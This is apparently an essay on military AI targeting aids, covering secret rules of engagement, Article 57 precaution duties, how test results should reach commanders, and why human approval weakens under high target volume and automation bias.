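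Frequent software updates are a reason to prefer the workshop's answer. Changing a rule of engagement can require a formal request, an authorisation and an implementing message, while a new version of the software might arrive every few weeks. An army could keep lasting decisions, such as who may approve a night attack, in the rules and put the limits for each software version in a directive that a lower headquarters can change the same day. Somebody would have to check that the directive never permits more than the rules do.

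### Why the rules are secret

Forces generally classify real rules of engagement at the same level as the operation's plan, and almost all reviewers of the Sanremo handbook's drafts thought this was necessary. According to Just Security, American operations orders from above brigade level must include the rules as a classified appendix. Much of the 2005 standing rules is also secret, but the part on self-defence is public.

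An enemy who read the gun crew's rules, for example, would send lorries down the road after sunset and get them across the open stretch within two minutes. He would also learn that the army doubts how well its aid works in the dark, and he could exploit this wherever else the army uses the same software.

Rules of engagement and test results are both usually secret, so outsiders can't check whether a force's rules match its evidence. There appears to be no public example of a rule that cites an AI system's trials. Even allied officers have trouble comparing their rules. Cole and colleagues wrote their handbook partly because officers came to international courses with national rules they weren't allowed to show one another.

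### What must a commander know?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers may not strike first and verify the target afterwards, as ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains in a discussion of attacks on data centres. "Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

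If a commander relies on an AI aid to verify targets, the quality of the verification depends on how well the aid works with the crew using it and in the conditions they face, so it isn't enough to know that the system passed its tests. The 2023 Political Declaration asks commanders to use "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as a conscious decision for each context, informed by the system's function, the user's training on it, the target, the surroundings and the law.

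Suppose the gun crew's commander receives a one-line summary of the 71 trials, "98.6% accurate". The summary is true, but it gives her no reason to treat the night differently. She needs the results and number of trials for each condition, the kinds of error, who the test crews were, and which software version they used. This would fit on a page. She doesn't need to calculate the 66%, but someone has to tell her that getting 11 out of 12 right is compatible with being wrong a third of the time.

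Test results can shape deployment and rules of engagement only if they reach the people who decide on them. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, traces the path from the developer through the people who buy and evaluate the system to the commander and the operator. He warns that applying abstract legal norms to technically complicated systems leads people to overlook factors, make poor decisions and communicate badly. For example, a tester who doesn't know what a lawyer will ask may never record how often the system mistakes farm lorries for troop carriers.

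If the data exist and the commander could get them with one call, asking for them is clearly feasible. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody ran the night trials. The commander can't organise them in the middle of a battle, and it would be perverse if an army could reduce its legal exposure by testing less. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* avoids that result by treating testing itself as a precaution the state must take. But this part of Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which doesn't obviously include a procurement official years earlier. The Protocol's more general duty of constant care to spare civilians better supports reading testing as a required precaution.

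The article proposes pass-or-fail tests to show that targeting software doesn't recommend attacks where a protected emblem such as the red cross is present. It also proposes that senior commanders confirm before deployment that a system has been validated for local civilian conditions and aid organisations, which would give them a good reason to ask for the results of night tests. These proposals are sensible even without the article's unproven speculation that algorithms may have helped select some past targets.

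Shoker and Dorsey (2026) add in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard, because a force able to take an extra precaution has less excuse for omitting it. Some lawyers argue instead that Article 57 requires a certain analysis, whoever or whatever performs it, so a machine might one day do the verifying. Test results would then matter even more, since they would be the main reason to trust the analysis.

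### Does human approval make up for thin testing?

Governments often answer doubts about a machine by promising that a person will approve every attack. This can work in the gun crew's case because the officer has the drone camera as a separate source of information, has 100 seconds to use it, and can refuse without penalty. Testers can also measure how many planted mistakes officers catch under those conditions.

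Without the camera, much of the protection is lost. An officer who sees only the crew's picture, already labeled by the aid, is likely to make the same mistake for the same reason, and automation bias makes agreement even more likely. The reviewers of the Minab target list may have been in this position if they consulted only the outdated record.

A high volume of requests similarly weakens the officer's check. Suppose he handles requests from three guns. At 100 seconds a check, he can review 36 requests an hour, which is plenty on a quiet night. During an attack, each gun might send 60 an hour, leaving him 20 seconds for each request. If he then catches 40% of mistakes instead of 85%, the worst plausible error rate rises from about 5% to 20%, even though an officer is still recorded as approving every target. A test that measured his catch rate on a quiet night would have led the army to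 underestimate the error rate during an attack.

Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only twenty seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The Sanremo handbook's model checklist for an attack has ten questions, which would leave two seconds for each, though other staff may have dealt with some beforehand. Spending half an hour on each target would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for a hundred reviewers. An army could provide that much labour, so the short checks were partly a choice about staff and speed.

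American forces have also sped up targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that they had ten times as many targets on the first day in Iran as they could process before Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, about one every three minutes. Unless the number of reviewers also grew tenfold, each target got less human time or software did part of the checking. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

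Software could also give reviewers more time. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon says that new tools, including a layer of civilian information for Maven, cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in one Army exercise. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. The percentage doesn't show which they did, or whether the faster checks were as accurate. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

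Some of the senators' 2026 bills began to address how much human judgement different systems need. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, as it stood in July, would have sorted military AI into two tiers of risk, each with a required level of human judgement. It would also have trained personnel to question and override the machine. Just Security objects that the proposals don't settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Each tier could specify all three, along with the share of machine errors that operators must catch in tests run at wartime speed.

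When volume is high and time is short, the arithmetic supports the doubts about human approval that Oliverio reported from September's hearing, but not as a general rule.

Human approval also affects who gets the blame. Völkerrechtsblog cites a New York Times account of an internal American report that attributed the Minab strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". It argues that human error is hard to separate from systems that shape how people process intelligence. When a person approves everything, almost any failure can count as that person's error, and the army may see no reason to re-examine the machine or the workload.

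Approvers don't always learn about their mistakes. In an example from Motley's Brookings essay, software confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one, but enemy fighters happen to be in that one too. The attack looks like a success, so everyone trusts the software a little more.

Rare errors are the hardest for a human approver to catch. If a machine makes one bad recommendation in a thousand, an officer who checks 36 an hour will see one about every 28 hours of continuous work, after agreeing with the machine hundreds of times. Human approval works best against frequent, obvious errors, which even a short series of trials would have found.
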